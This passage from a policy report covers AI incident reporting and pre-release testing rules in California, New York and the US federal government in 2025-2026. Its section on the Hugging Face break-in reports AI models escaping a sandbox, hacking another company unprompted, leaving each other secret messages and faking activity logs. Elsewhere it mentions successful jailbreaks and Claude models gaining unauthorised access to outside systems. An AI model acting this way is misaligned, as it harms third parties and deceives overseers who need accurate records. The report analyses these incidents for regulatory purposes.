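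The amendments of 5 September also narrowed the range of incidents that developers must report. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

| Incident | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
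| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this | Always reportable | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Reportable | Reportable |

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both follow the same model of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. New York shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

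### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service that fetches software packages. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic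 governance of frontier AI, part II*.

SB 53 reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official there, told legislators that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Snow did not specify which threshold, so the models may also have been below 10^26 FLOP.

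Even for models above the 10^26 FLOP threshold, the definition of a critical safety incident was an obstacle to mandatory reporting. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to the deception category and only to tests designed to elicit deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, and they consider it unclear whether the law covered the incident.

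The loss-of-control category fits the events best, but it does not apply because nobody died or suffered bodily injury. The damage was also far below the level of a catastrophic risk, which leaves only the deception category. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evaluation group METR later found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. This makes deception easier to argue, but the incident would still have to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet.

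The models arguably showed abilities listed in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and the break-in caused limited financial harm. The incident therefore fell outside the definition mainly because of the level of harm the law requires. Under the July 2025 draft, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident, either as deception or as a loss of control that damaged another company's property.

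Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. This is plausible, since that bill did not require an injury before a developer had to report. But the models would have had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million, and someone would have had to show that the incident increased the risk of a critical harm. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that SB 1047 would have started work on mandatory audits and required companies to take more precautions. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

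### California's review of November 2026

By late August OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In September Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cited AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols and apparent attempts to use AI to create bioweapons. The order led to a review by the state's Government Operations Agency with four outside experts.

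The agency published its recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and maintain verified procedures for shutting models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

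The recommendations on audits and shutdown would bring back parts of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The recommendation for wider incident reporting is the most directly relevant to the Hugging Face case. Most of the recommendations would need legislation after Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

The governor's summary proposes no new compute threshold, a question SB 53 deals with separately. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. An earlier draft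 of the bill would have let the Attorney General redefine the covered developers by regulation, but now only the Legislature can change the definitions.

### 10^25 or 10^26

In June 2026 Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP combined with a test of the developer's revenue or research spending. The EU's presumption uses the same compute threshold but has no such test. Anthropic's proposal would cover the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier table, which is below California's threshold, if its developer met the revenue or spending test.

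David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden small developers. This would be a strong objection to a compute threshold alone, since Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of that size costs only about $7 million. It is much weaker against the combined proposal, because a small developer could cross 10^25 and still be exempt under the size test. The objection still partly applies to young companies with little revenue but large research budgets, which the spending test might cover, depending on where its threshold is set.

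The size test would also leave a small company with an unusually dangerous model outside the law. Sacks's objection does not cover this problem, which Newsom raised about SB 1047.

In December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. The statement supports Anthropic's own proposal, but it also implies that most of the company's recent models are not frontier models under SB 53. A company that has trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer, and it must publish a safety framework if its revenue is high enough. But the framework and the release reports have to cover only its frontier models, so they can leave out most of its new models.

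Since Anthropic's models are among the most capable, this is strong evidence that 10^26 no longer separates frontier models from the rest. The April 2024 version of SB 1047 included an alternative test based on performance, which would probably have covered these models because it compared new models with what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. But that test would have been harder to apply before training than a compute count.

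A lower training threshold could bring more of the models involved in incidents like the Hugging Face break-in under the law. At the August hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic asked whether legislators should lower it now that less capable models were also doing dangerous things. Guru noted that one of the models in Anthropic's own security incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, was not a frontier model. A lower threshold would not by itself have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable, because the incident would still have had to meet the law's definition of harm.

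## Testing before release: the US and UK agreements and the classified threshold of 2026

Since 2024, AI companies have let the American and British governments test unreleased models for dangerous capabilities, although neither country has a statute that defines the term. In June 2026 the US government adopted a definition that depends on a classified test, so outsiders cannot tell where the threshold is.

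### Access by agreement

Britain set up the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, when leading AI companies at the Bletchley Park summit agreed to let governments test their new models, though no law required it. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department created after President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave the US institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release and provided for joint research on evaluating models and reducing their risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024). The US institute planned to work closely with UK AISI in suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

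The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. They gave the institute no power to block or delay a release, or to make a company fix problems found in testing.

This also helps explain how the institutes could start work without a legal definition of a dangerous capability. Developers need to know in advance whether a statute's duties apply to them, but the parties to a voluntary agreement can decide what it covers one model at a time. NIST announced neither a compute threshold nor a list of capabilities. The drawback is that a company can stay out by not signing.

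### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The two institutes carried out their first joint pre-release test in autumn 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, tried to get around its safeguards, and compared its scores with those of earlier models, including OpenAI's o1-preview. Their joint report appeared in November, about four weeks after the model's release.

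| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US institute) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level (UK institute) | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US institute) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks (UK institute) | 66% | 64% |

In the machine-learning test, 100% stood for the best improvement humans had achieved. The other figures are shares of tasks solved. The American testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), and most worked.

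Claude scored slightly below the best comparison model in the American hacking test and above it in the British one. A law that used a hacking score as its threshold would therefore have to specify the exact test. The institutes measured Claude against other models, much as the EU AI Act does with high-impact capabilities. They did not set a score above which a model would be dangerous or say whether Anthropic should release this model.

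### What the institutes test and publish in 2026

Both institutes changed their names in 2025, Britain's to the AI Security Institute and the American one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its existing partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026).

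By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Its tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced safeguards or none. Testing these versions measures the capability itself, which Executive Order 14110 and the early drafts of SB 1047 also tried to define, but provides less information about the risk from the released product.

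But CAISI's position in the government was weak. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) reports that the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the new agreements without explaining why.

In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the president's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026) summarises. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish its research where possible, according to his office (2026).

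UK AISI continued to publish its test results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

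### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic had at first given Mythos only to selected partners because of the model's hacking abilities. The announcement of Mythos began the process that led to Executive Order 14409, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 covers the release of new models.

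Section 3(a) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then decides which models qualify. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

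Section 3(b) told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers, who can use it to do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

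An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day review period, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days come before the model's release to trusted partners, not its release to the public. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long partners can have the model to themselves.

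Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense (2026), objected that developers can decline to give access to their models but cannot opt out of the NSA's label. He is right, but the order attaches no duty or penalty to the label.

The definition is also much narrower than its predecessor in Executive Order 14110, which mentioned weapons of mass destruction and evasion of human control as well as cyberattacks. Under section 3(a), a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI can still test for biological dangers under its own agreements.

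### A secret benchmark or a published number

Before training, a developer planning the 400-billion-parameter model from the first section can calculate whether the model will exceed the European and Californian compute thresholds. The developer cannot do the same for the classified threshold under Executive Order 14409, because it knows neither the test nor the qualifying score. It has to ask the government, which needs a working model to test.

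A capability test can catch a model that becomes dangerously capable with relatively little training compute, which a compute threshold could miss. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls such a benchmark a "sturdier foundation" for reviewing models than Biden's order. Keeping the questions secret also helps, because developers cannot train a model to do well or badly on questions they have never seen.

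But the government could keep its test questions secret and still publish a threshold. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) compares the order with export controls on encryption, which for decades had published limits on key length while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. De Mooy proposes a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by classified tests. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommended, and developers would know when to expect a review.

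The Federation of American Scientists raises the separate problem that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Outsiders could check some of those decisions if the threshold were public, but because it is classified, they have to trust the director.

### The directive against Anthropic

The government's first major intervention after the order did not use the new process. On 12 June, before the August deadline for the benchmark, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026).

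The directive suspended access for every foreign national, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* (2026).

Officials told the news site Axios that they had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. They seem to have feared that a jailbreak would give unapproved users access to Fable's hacking abilities. One official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Some security experts disagreed, and Tech Policy Press reports that a group organised by Alex Stamos urged the administration to reverse the decision. The government lifted the restrictions on 1 July, after 19 days.

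The basis for such a directive in export law is doubtful. US rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this theory does not apply well here, because the Commerce Department has said that potential access to outputs that do not yet exist is not a release. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

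### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested the limited release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July.

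OpenAI's models began their attack on Hugging Face the next day. The attack shows that a review before release can miss what happens inside a company, but not that the review of GPT-5.6 failed, because it came out of an internal test and not from the released product. The framework the administration completed in August has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026).

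In July the government went further and began deciding which organisations could use new frontier models early, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. De Mooy writes that roughly 100 organisations have access and that nobody has published the criteria for choosing them.

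### The unpublished framework

The administration showed its finished framework to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies on 4 August, and told them it would not publish the text. According to Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026), a covered frontier model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". What counts as state-of-the-art also changes as models improve, as does what counts as "high-impact capabilities" in the EU.

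The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is hard to justify on security grounds, because a developer cannot recall an open model after discovering that it is dangerous. Officials told companies that they might include open models later, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Even then, a voluntary framework would do little about Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models.

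The secrecy also works against the framework's purpose. Semafor reports that companies that did not attend the meeting may decline to take part because they know too little about the framework. Axios reports that even those that attended are relying largely on memory.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the executive branch now decides, without oversight from Congress or the public, which AI products reach the market. The government soon released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that the government had redacted almost everything of interest.

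On 30 October the White House withheld another 30 records in full and supplied only an index, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records, mostly emails, notified AI companies of the trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest of these is dated 25 June, the day before the limited release of GPT-5.6 and more than a month before the framework's date.

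### Licensing without a statute

Critics with different political views call the result a de facto licensing system. Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress makes this argument, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the arrangement is more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's. Under an ordinary licensing system, a company breaks the law if it releases a product without permission. No American statute requires permission for AI models, and according to Just Security, courts would probably be quick to block a permit system that had no statute behind it.

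The argument for the critics' description is based on what companies can expect if they refuse a government request. Anthropic did not pause when officials asked, and lost the use of its two best models for 19 days. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI agreed to a limited release that it did not want. Two cases are not a settled system, but other developers now have good reason to ask the government before they release a powerful model. The emails about cleared partners also show that the government was doing more than giving advice.

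The administration's best argument is speed, since a model that can break into company networks may be on sale long before a legislature acts. California took 19 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53, while the order allowed 60 days for the framework. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach" that balances innovation and security. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a federal law.

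The need to act quickly can justify an emergency restriction, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the rules unpublished months later. The government cites national security for withholding the framework and says disclosure could cause "grave damage". For the emails, it also cites companies' confidential customer lists. These are plausible reasons to withhold test methods and partners' names, but they do not obviously apply to the types of capability that lead to a review, the number of models reviewed or the length of each review.

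The government identifies one record as covering its legal authority, a draft executive order from May. It withholds that draft under an exemption for presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice, again without citing national security. Because the draft is withheld and the signed order names no specific statute, the public cannot see what legal basis the administration relies on.

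Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had tried to label a supply chain risk. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether it would have treated a competitor's model the same way.

### Britain's position

Britain has kept to voluntary testing. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but in early December 2026 the country still had no dedicated AI statute. UK AISI can publish its findings and press a company to make changes, but it cannot demand access to a model or stop a release.

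UK AISI also depends on American companies for most of the models it tests. The June directive, taken literally, would have cut off British testers along with every other foreign national. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, Conner (2026) says it is still unknown whether the secret framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models even if their developers wanted to provide it.
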